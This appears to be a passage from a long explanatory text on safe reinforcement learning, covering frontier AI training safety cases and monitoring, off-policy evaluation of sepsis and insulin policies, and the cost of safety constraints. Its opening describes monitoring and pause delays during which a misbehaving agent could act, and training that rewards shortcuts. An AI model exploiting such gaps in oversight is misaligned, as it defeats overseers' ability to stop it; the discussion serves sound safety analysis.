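Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the safety case (another name for an assurance case) to the decision to *deploy* a system. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that companies explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, and counted training as development. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

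The proposal has three parts, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- *Alignment*: developers should clean up training tasks and avoid rewarding shortcuts, so that the model has less tendency to misbehave.
- *Containment*: they should repeatedly attack their own closed environments with recent versions of the model, and keep records that nobody can alter.
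- *Monitoring*: they should watch agents live and alert someone on call when an agent misbehaves.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes how training runs would be managed. Several senior people would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The people responsible for the run would be held accountable for incidents in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

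Pausing a training run harms nobody, which makes it a better fallback than most machines have. A drone, for example, falls if it stops in flight. The weak point is the delay before the pause. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to stop the run. IT之家 later reported a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That control shortens only the last step, and an agent can still do a great deal in the hour before it.

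By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also says frontier models should train without live internet access. This resembles the expansion of a safe set, since the model starts in a closed environment and gets wider access at each stage. But OpenAI has no equivalent of $L$, the constant that limits how much worse things can get one step further out, so its reviewers have to judge whether good behaviour in a closed environment predicts good behaviour with more access.

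OpenAI's leaders have since proposed extending such requirements to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

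The argument about the two worlds rules out safe learning without prior knowledge. Whether learning in the real world is acceptable with prior knowledge depends on how often that knowledge is wrong, which researchers could measure. An independent laboratory could give two copies of a machine the same starting policy, freeze one, let the other keep learning, and total the harm each causes during training and use. The race-car tests compared rewards in roughly this way, and in those by Wendl and colleagues, the frozen policy earned about half as much as the one that kept learning. These tests don't show whether freezing the policy or continuing to learn would cause less harm over a long period in changing conditions.

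Such a study would need many complete training runs. Supporting a claim of δ = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs without a violation. Further runs should start from prior knowledge that is wrong in realistic ways, such as a simulator that overstates the tyres' grip, because developers will sometimes make that mistake and the proofs don't cover it. People would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Someone who accepts no chance of a death in training will reject learning in the real world whenever a death is possible, however many runs finish without a violation.

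For language-model agents, the missing evidence is simpler. Outsiders would need to know how many training runs took place, how many affected external systems, and whether the repairs work. They can't calculate a failure rate from a count of 100 organisations without knowing the number of runs.

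## Whether past data can show that a new policy is safe

Most medical researchers train policies on hospital records because trial and error could harm patients. Thomas and colleagues argue that these records can also justify releasing a policy if a confidence bound computed from them shows that the policy does no more harm than current practice. Critics accept the statistics but doubt that medical records meet the assumptions. Intensive care involves many decisions in a row, doctors rarely write down all their reasons, and some treatments hardly ever appear in the records. The debate has centred on a sepsis treatment program that its developers estimated to be much better than doctors.

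### How the evidence shrinks with each decision

An importance weight is the product of one ratio for each decision in the episode. Suppose doctors choose each of two treatments half the time, and a new policy chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. Each decision multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the doctor chose the treatment the new policy usually chooses, and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 otherwise. After 10 decisions, the largest weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Only one patient in 1,024 gets that weight, but these patients account for 35 per cent of the total weight.

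The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left. Because the weights average 1, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1.8^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.2^2\right)^T = 1.64^T$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes and $T$ the number of decisions in each. The table shows the result for 10,000 episodes.

| Decisions per episode | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
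|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 843 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 71 |
| 14 | 3,750 | 1,020 | 10 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

With 20 decisions per episode, records from 10,000 patients provide less information than one patient treated under the new policy. A hospital would need records from 1.4 million patients to reach an effective sample size of 71.

The loss is much smaller if the new policy stays close to the old one. If it chose its most common treatment 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, each decision would multiply the mean squared weight by only 1.04, and 10,000 episodes of 20 decisions would still provide about as much information as 4,600 episodes run under the new policy. Records can therefore support a small change to a long course of treatment, or a large change to a single decision, but rarely a large change to a long course. The simulated diabetes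 experiment was a favourable case because each day counted as a separate episode and the calculator drew its settings once a day, so each episode had only one such decision.

### Estimators that waste less of the data

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the earlier example with two insulin settings, ordinary weighting counted a typical B day as 2.22. The weighted estimate from that day alone is 0.74, the day's actual return, because the weight cancels. But the cancelling also introduces a bias, so the average of many single-day estimates is 0.50, the current policy's value, instead of the candidate's 0.62. The bias shrinks as records accumulate, but only slowly when a few records carry most of the weight.

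A *model-based* estimator learns from the records how patients respond to each treatment and then simulates the new policy. It has no weights to multiply, so its results vary much less from one data set to another. But any error in the model affects the estimate, and more data may not remove it. If the model's simplifications make it understate the value of both insulin settings by 0.04, the estimated value of the candidate will be 0.58, however many days of data the model learns from.

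A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V = \frac1n \sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(R_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat Q$ is the return that the model predicts. In the example, the model's 0.58 plus an average weighted error of 0.04 gives the correct 0.62. The weights now multiply small errors instead of whole returns, so the estimate is also steadier. It is right on average if either the model or the weights are right, which explains the name. If the model is poor and the episodes are long, the correction can vary as wildly as the ordinary estimate.

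In a hospital, the weights are also uncertain. An insulin calculator that draws its settings at random can log the probability of each draw, but researchers have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment. If those estimates are 10 per cent too low at every decision, a weight built from 14 decisions will be more than four times its correct value.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support patients' circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for these doses, learned entirely from patient records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

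The researchers developed the treatment policy on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Each treatment combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible treatments. The learning algorithm received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient died.

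To build the Markov decision process, the researchers counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the program to treatments that doctors used fairly often. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings, evaluated each resulting policy by weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest 95 per cent lower bound. The test in other hospitals guards against the possibility that this policy scored best only by luck.

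In those hospitals, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimate is too optimistic. Later rewards counted slightly less (γ = 0.99), and the Boston episodes averaged about 14 steps. If episodes elsewhere were similar, each survivor contributed about 88 to the average and each death about −88. The doctors' score then corresponds to a death rate of about 18 per cent, close to the 16 per cent that those hospitals recorded. The policy's score corresponds to about 2 per cent. Preventing almost nine in ten deaths through better doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*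 (2023) cites a smaller potential reduction in the death rate from such models, from around 13 per cent to around 5.

The estimate may rest on very few patients. Suppose doctors agreed with the policy on half of all decisions, independently each time. One patient in 16,384 would match it 14 times in a row, or about five of the 79,073. Komorowski and colleagues kept other patients in the calculation by assuming that the policy departs from its own advice 1 per cent of the time, but in this example a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight to about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. Doctors probably agree with the policy more often when patients need little treatment, so more patients would match, but they would be less typical of people with sepsis.

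### The dispute over its score

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy that gave no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to the estimator, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently. Deaths in difficult cases therefore barely lower a policy's score if it would have treated those patients differently from their doctors.

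For example, suppose half of all patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and survive 95 per cent of the time. The other half are severely ill, and doctors always give them drugs. With drugs, 70 per cent of the severely ill survive, but only 20 per cent would survive without them. The overall survival rate is 82.5 per cent under the doctors' policy and would be 57.5 per cent under a no-drug policy. Ordinary importance sampling gives the severely ill a weight of zero but still counts them in $n$, so its estimate for the no-drug policy is 47.5 per cent, which is too low and therefore cautious. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, which comes only from the mildly ill, so its estimate is 95 per cent.

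In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias explains their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their answer rules out that error, but the larger worry is that if an estimator can rank a deadly policy above current practice, a high score from it is weak evidence for any policy that departs far from what doctors do.

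Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period, and their program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example came from a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They added that a data set in which everyone received both drugs leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. These objections are fair, and the example doesn't show how the original program would have treated that patient.

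The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to get some reward for keeping blood pressure normal, because a reward that arrives only at the end teaches it little about what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments that improve short-term readings have sometimes worsened long-term survival. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse. Within one step, a patient's pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record then seems to show that the doctor gave a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure.

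Komorowski and colleagues defended their model by simulating 2.5 million patient courses. In the simulation, 22.47 per cent of patients died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the match doesn't test the model's predictions about different treatment. The researchers also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

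The two sides held similar views on whether the system was ready for use. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it needed prospective trials.

### Missing reasons and rare treatments

All these estimators assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An unrecorded factor that influenced both is called a *hidden confounder*. Suppose 2,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look worse to a doctor at the bedside. A drug would cut the death rate from 50 per cent to 40 per cent among those who look worse, and from 10 per cent to 8 per cent among the others. Doctors give it to 800 of the 1,000 who look worse and to 200 of the other 1,000.

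| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, looked worse | 800 | 320 |
| Treated, looked better | 200 | 16 |
| Untreated, looked worse | 200 | 100 |
| Untreated, looked better | 800 | 80 |

The drug lowers the risk of death by a fifth in both groups, but 34 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 18 per cent of untreated patients. A program that learned from these records would withhold the drug, and all the estimators above would give its policy a good score. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true" and notes that records omit, for example, a clinician's overall impression of the patient. It advises treating most such results as hypotheses.

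Rare treatments cause a separate problem, even in complete records. Suppose ten treatments each appear five times for patients in a certain state, and 80 per cent of patients survive whichever one they get. Each treatment has a 33 per cent chance that all five of its patients survived, so the chance that at least one treatment has a perfect record is 98 per cent. A program looking for the best treatment will pick one with a perfect record, even though it is no better than the others. Raising the minimum number of times a treatment must appear in the data reduces this risk, but it also excludes more of the unusual treatments that might be improvements.

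Records may also contain too little information about the effect of a dose. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) used hourly data from 33,779 patients to train 81 neural networks to predict how ill a sepsis patient would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later. The networks predicted almost equally well with or without the doses that doctors gave in the meantime, and replacing the real doses with zeros or with other patients' doses also made little difference. Doctors' doses were hard to predict, so the treatments did vary, but apparently not in ways that measurably changed the course of the disease. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might find an effect. Until one does, a large benefit estimated from similar records is suspect, because it has to come from an effect that these networks could not detect.

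### The 2019 guidelines

In January 2019, *Nature Medicine* published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* by Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including three developers of the AI Clinician. The paper lists three questions: whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients in the data received treatment that resembles the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. The reward may omit something doctors care about, or medical practice may change, so experts should be able to inspect what the policy recommends before anyone follows it.

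Past records could still be enough to approve a new policy. A policy that makes a single decision and stays close to current practice could pass all three questions if the probabilities of past choices were logged. The AI Clinician's evidence was weak on the first two questions because its developers had to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, and its recommendations often differed from what doctors did over about 14 decisions.

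### Learned policies at the bedside

Clinical studies measure a new policy's outcomes directly instead of estimating them from past data. In one of the earliest, reported in 2010, Brett Moore and colleagues used a reinforcement learning program to control the flow of propofol, a drug that induces unconsciousness, in healthy volunteers. The program had learned on simulated patients, and it adjusted the dose using a measure of brain activity. Its control was accurate and stable compared with published results for other controllers. But healthy volunteers under close observation are much easier to manage than surgical patients, and the study had no comparison group.

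Reinforcement learning for anaesthesia has made little visible progress towards use in patients since then. The summary table of *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three reinforcement learning studies, published between 2023 and 2025, and all are simulations. Automatic dosing itself is not the obstacle, because it has already been tested in patients. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three hospitals to automatic or manual control of propofol, but it does not describe the controller as learned.

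Research on insulin dosing has gone further, to treating patients with a learned policy. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a model of how glucose responds to insulin, then used this model to train a dosing policy in simulation. They kept the policy close to current practice by also training it to imitate doctors' doses. They compared its recommendations with those of doctors on past cases, had specialists judge its recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients, and then used it to treat 16 patients for five days.

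Doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations in the final trial. Average glucose fell from about 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last, and time in range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients the true rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. The trial also had no control group, so it can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of hospital meals and closer attention.

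*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, by a group with several of the same members, that did have a control group. For five days, 149 patients in three Shanghai hospitals received insulin doses chosen either by a program or by senior specialists, with patients assigned at random. Time in range averaged 76.4 per cent with the program and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the program, which ruled out a loss of 6 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance. No patient's glucose fell below 40 mg/dL, and similar numbers in each group had readings below 54 or above 360. The only other reported harm was a bruise from a glucose sensor.

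Ying and colleagues describe their program as artificial intelligence but not as reinforcement learning, so the trial is only indirect evidence for learned policies. The trial also tested the program together with a doctor who reviewed every dose. Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, which could mean either that the advice was good or that the doctors had stopped checking it carefully.

The evidence for learned insulin dosing policies after heart surgery is still mostly retrospective. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a policy trained on data from 5,228 patients. In records from two groups of patients, the policy's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians'. Reviewers also rated its doses about the same as, or higher than, those of senior clinicians. None of these tests shows what would have happened to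 patients if they had received the policy's doses.

### Sepsis advice in simulated cases

The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in British hospitals, according to the trade report *AI Clinician Can Aid Doctors in Treating Sepsis Patients*. Later published work has studied doctors with simulated patients instead. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with the AI Clinician's dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins in a simulated intensive care unit and received both safe and unsafe advice on six sepsis cases.

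Deciding what counts as unsafe advice was difficult. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that sepsis has no agreed correct dose, and that a program meant to improve on current practice must sometimes recommend something doctors would not do. A doctor who rejects every unusual dose will block improvements as well as dangerous errors, while one who accepts them all provides no protection.

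Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied both the records and the doctors' response. Their model compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality for the next four hours, rather than planning a whole course of treatment. Using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that the model would do better overall than the original doctors. Its advantage was significantly smaller, and possibly negative, for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose reasonable treatments varied widely. The overall average did not show this weakness, which affects the patients doctors most need help with.

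The researchers then gave 228 critical care doctors up to six complex written cases, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment. Without advice, doctors chose one of the best treatments 47.1 per cent of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have achieved only 31.8 per cent. Doctors who saw the recommendation achieved 56.3 per cent, though the gain over unaided doctors was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a slightly different dose, which was often better. But doctors who saw a recommendation were also more likely than unaided doctors to choose that exact treatment, by about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

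An estimate that assumes doctors always follow a policy can therefore differ greatly from what happens when they use it. Tired staff who accept nearly every recommendation might not correct poor advice the way these doctors did. The doctors also worked on written cases, so no patient benefited or came to harm, and their median decision time was under two minutes.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

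A randomised trial would show whether a policy improves on current practice, but smaller effects need larger trials. If the AI Clinician could cut deaths from 16 per cent to 2, a trial with about 60 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a more believable fall of two percentage points would take about 5,100 in each group. Detecting rare harms also takes large trials. To detect a doubling of severe hypoglycaemia from 1 per cent of patients to 2, an insulin trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, roughly 30 times as many as Ying and colleagues had.

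Hospitals could also collect better records. When doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, a computer could choose between them at random, with the patient's consent, and record the probability of the dose it chose. The choice would then not depend on anything missing from the records, and importance weights would use known probabilities. These records could provide evidence for changes within the range of doses that doctors already accept, but not for doses outside it.

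Neither step would show whether ordinary records can be trusted. Researchers could test that by using records to estimate how a learned policy will perform, publishing the estimate before each trial begins, and comparing it with the result. A few accurate predictions about insulin would not justify confidence in estimates for sepsis treatment, where each decision affects later ones over several days and doctors leave more of their reasons unrecorded. But a series of accurate predictions for one type of treatment would justify a hospital approving the next small change from records alone. If the estimates were repeatedly too favourable, the hospital would know to use records only to choose which policies to try, and to base approval on trials.

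## How much performance safety costs

A safety requirement can have three drawbacks. The best policy that meets it may earn a lower return than the best policy overall, finding that policy may take more data, and the requirement may delay the use of a better policy. For example, if a hospital waits for a trial before approving a new insulin policy, its patients stay on the old one in the meantime, which harms them if the new policy is better. These drawbacks are easy to confuse. A policy that performs poorly under a strict limit may be the best one the limit allows, or it may just need more training.

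### Return under tighter limits

In the two-route delivery example, the best return is 6 per trip with a crash limit of 0.01, 7 with a limit of 0.02 and 10 with a limit of 0.05. Raising the limit above 0.05 doesn't increase the return, because the vehicle already takes the fast route every time. The multiplier is the slope of the best return plotted against the limit, and Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the price of a constraint. Loosening a limit can never lower the best return, since every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one.

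Measured curves can break this rule because the trained policies they show may not be the best possible. *OmniPiano* (2026) trains simulated robot hands to play the piano, in this case with a limit on actuator power. It ran two algorithms, CPO and CUP, three times each for 5 million steps at each of four cost limits, from 4.32 to 144 per episode. CPO earned less reward and pressed keys less accurately under the two stricter limits. CUP was least accurate under the loosest limit. Safety can't explain that result, so it must come from chance or a problem in training. Both algorithms finished above the strictest limit, so their scores there don't show how much performance would be lost by meeting it.

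The amount of performance lost to safety also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to six simulated robot tasks. Returns fell to near zero for all four methods when the robot had to push a box or press buttons, but not when it had to run or reach a goal. The paper concludes that limits should depend on how difficult the task is. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but if the cost represents injuries, a harder task doesn't justify allowing more of them.

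Some of the return is lost because of the algorithm rather than the safety limit. In the goal-reaching task, one method earned 23.4 at a cost of 18.5, while another earned 5.8 at a cost of 8.2. Both met the limit, but the second gave up three quarters of the return by being more cautious than the limit required. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that, in one test, two methods cut cost by 91 per cent but kept only 14 and 20 per cent of the reward of an unconstrained program. The paper's own method cut cost by 92 per cent and kept more of the reward. The large losses of the multiplier methods in Safety Gym may likewise be greater than its limit required.

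### When safety costs nothing

A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no available policy improves on its safety or return without worsening the other. Operators have to trade safety against return only on this frontier, and trained policies often fall short of it. *SHAPO* (2026) modified four existing algorithms and reports that safety, return or both improved on every task. On one navigation task, the change made the safest algorithm safer without reducing its return.

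Hao and colleagues deliberately use this room for improvement. Their algorithm computes one change to the policy that would raise the return and another that would lower the risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what is left. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each update raises the return and lowers the risk. When the two changes point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left to combine, and lowering the risk further means accepting a lower return.

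*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not lower the return that a learner can eventually reach under the safety requirement. A perfect filter replaces only actions that could take the system out of the recoverable set. Any policy that is always safe therefore passes through unchanged, so the learner can still match the return of the best safe policy. It can't exceed that return, because the filter makes every policy safe. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, so algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge.

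In one set of experiments on Safety Gymnasium, filtered learners committed no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered ones. An unfiltered learner has every option that a filtered one has, so any advantage from filtering must come from faster learning and could shrink with longer training. Filtered learners probably learn faster because they don't spend their training on crashes and the states that lead to them. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded car also learned faster than an unshielded one.

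The theorem compares the filtered learner with the best *safe* policy, so if the best-performing policy is dangerous, forbidding it still reduces performance. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter, but real filters block some safe actions because their models are uncertain. For a car 40 metres from an obstacle, a filter that correctly assumes braking of 5 m/s² allows a speed of 20 m/s. If it cautiously assumes 4 m/s², it allows 17.9 m/s, and at 3 m/s² only 15.5 m/s. Testing the brakes could recover some of this lost speed. Similarly, the cautious margins that Vignola and colleagues use during learning shrink as data accumulate.

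### How much more data a strict limit needs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data a program needs to find a good policy within a cost limit. They assume a simulator that can produce a sample of the next state for any state and action. The program must return a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best that the limit allows. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases, the program must succeed with a probability that the user chooses. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the numbers of samples are

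$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The slack $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy.

A limit that allows small violations requires about as much data as a problem with no constraint. A strict limit multiplies that amount by $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the slack. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the slack as a share of the largest possible total cost.

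| Slack, as a share of the largest possible cost | Data for a strict limit, relative to a relaxed one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times |

Slack matters because a program that must not exceed a risk limit has to stay some distance below it, in case it underestimates the risk. Suppose a delivery route earns 10 per trip and has an estimated crash probability of 0.02, which is the limit. The safest alternative is a long detour that earns nothing and has a known crash probability of 0.01, so the slack is 0.01. If the estimate for the main route could be 0.001 too low, the vehicle must keep its average estimated crash probability at or below 0.019. It then has to take the detour on a tenth of its trips, which lowers average earnings by 1 per trip.

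If the detour's crash probability were 0.019, the slack would be only 0.001, and the same possible error would force the vehicle to take the detour every time and lose all 10 units. Keeping the loss at 1 unit would require an estimate ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as many trips (about 5.3 million instead of 53,000 at 95 per cent confidence).

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems under a strict limit, though many real problems will be easier. Because costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero leaves no slack, and the figure for a strict limit becomes infinite. Safety filters can enforce a limit of zero only because someone supplies a model that identifies the safe actions.

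*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends these results to a more realistic setting, where the program has no simulator and learns from ordinary episodes of $H$ steps. It needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under a relaxed limit and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under a strict one. In Safety Gym, an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, so the slack $\zeta$ is at most 25. By these formulas, a strict limit would need at least (1,000/25)² = 1,600 times as much data as a relaxed one. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem covers a finite number of states and Safety Gym's robots move continuously. The final policy is a random mixture of those used during learning, some of which may exceed the limit on their own.

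*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies systems that run indefinitely and are judged by their long-run average. It still assumes a simulator and proves that the factor of $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable in this setting too. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows several limits at once. With $m$ limits, its bound grows by a factor of $m$ in the relaxed case and $m^3$ in the strict one. An insulin calculator with three strict limits could therefore need 27 times as much data as one with a single strict limit, although a better algorithm might need less.

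These figures all grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot with cameras. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) removes this dependence for problems whose transitions follow a small number of hidden features. But its bound on the average error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of training rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many episodes in Liu and colleagues' result. Halving the slack also multiplies the number of rounds by 16, and nobody has yet shown whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

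### What waiting for approval costs

Once a developer has a better policy, it still takes data to show that the policy is better. Suppose a test compares the policy's average return with the known average of the baseline. The number of episodes it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\delta} + z_{0.8})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true improvement and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return from one episode to the next. The constant $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and 2.326 for δ = 0.01. The constant $z_{0.8}$, which is 0.842, gives a truly better policy an 80 per cent chance of passing, known as 80 per cent *power*. The table uses σ = 1 and assumes that the old policy stays in use during the wait.

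| Improvement per episode | δ | Episodes needed | Return lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 620 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 125 |

The total return lost while waiting is greater for smaller improvements, because halving the improvement quadruples the number of episodes needed. The length of the wait also depends on how quickly episodes arrive. Collecting 620 episodes would take 20 months with a single patient if each episode lasts a day, but less than a day with a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make one trip a day.

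In the earlier example with two insulin settings, the better policy passed after about 155 test episodes if its measured average exactly equalled its true value. In practice, the measured average would fall below the true value about half the time, and with 155 episodes the algorithm would then return "no solution found". Raising the chance of approval, known as the test's power, to 80 per cent takes about 350 episodes.

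A stricter test can still be worth the delay. Suppose a candidate policy is equally likely to be better than the baseline by 0.1 per episode or to be harmful. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds about 380 episodes to the test, which loses 38 units of return if the candidate is better. If it is harmful, the stricter test reduces the chance of releasing it by up to four percentage points. The stricter test is worthwhile only if a bad release would do more than about 38/0.04 = 950 units of damage before someone withdrew it. A policy that is worse by 0.1 per episode would take 9,500 episodes to do that much damage, while one that is worse by 10 would take 95.

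In medicine, patients can die because a good policy is delayed or because a harmful one is adopted. If a new sepsis policy cuts deaths from 16 per cent to 14, then in a trial with 5,100 patients in each group, about 100 patients in the control group will die whom the policy would have saved. If a hospital skips the trial and the policy instead raises deaths by two percentage points, it causes about 100 extra deaths among 5,100 patients. The trial has an end date, but a harmful policy in general use may continue for years before anyone notices.

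Developers can shorten the wait without relaxing δ. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of episodes needed to a quarter, which is why Thomas and colleagues used a patient model, even an inaccurate one, to remove noise from their estimates. A staged release can also give some users the new policy early, but those users bear the risk that it is harmful.

### Whether safety should have a price

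People who treat safety as one objective among several point out that any operator who makes deliveries already accepts some risk. An operator who refuses to weigh crashes against return still faces the trade-off, but will find it harder to examine and may choose inconsistently, such as by giving up 100 units of return to avoid a crash on one route while accepting a similar crash on another to save 10. A rule that blocks every uncertain policy doesn't improve safety if the policy already in use is more dangerous.

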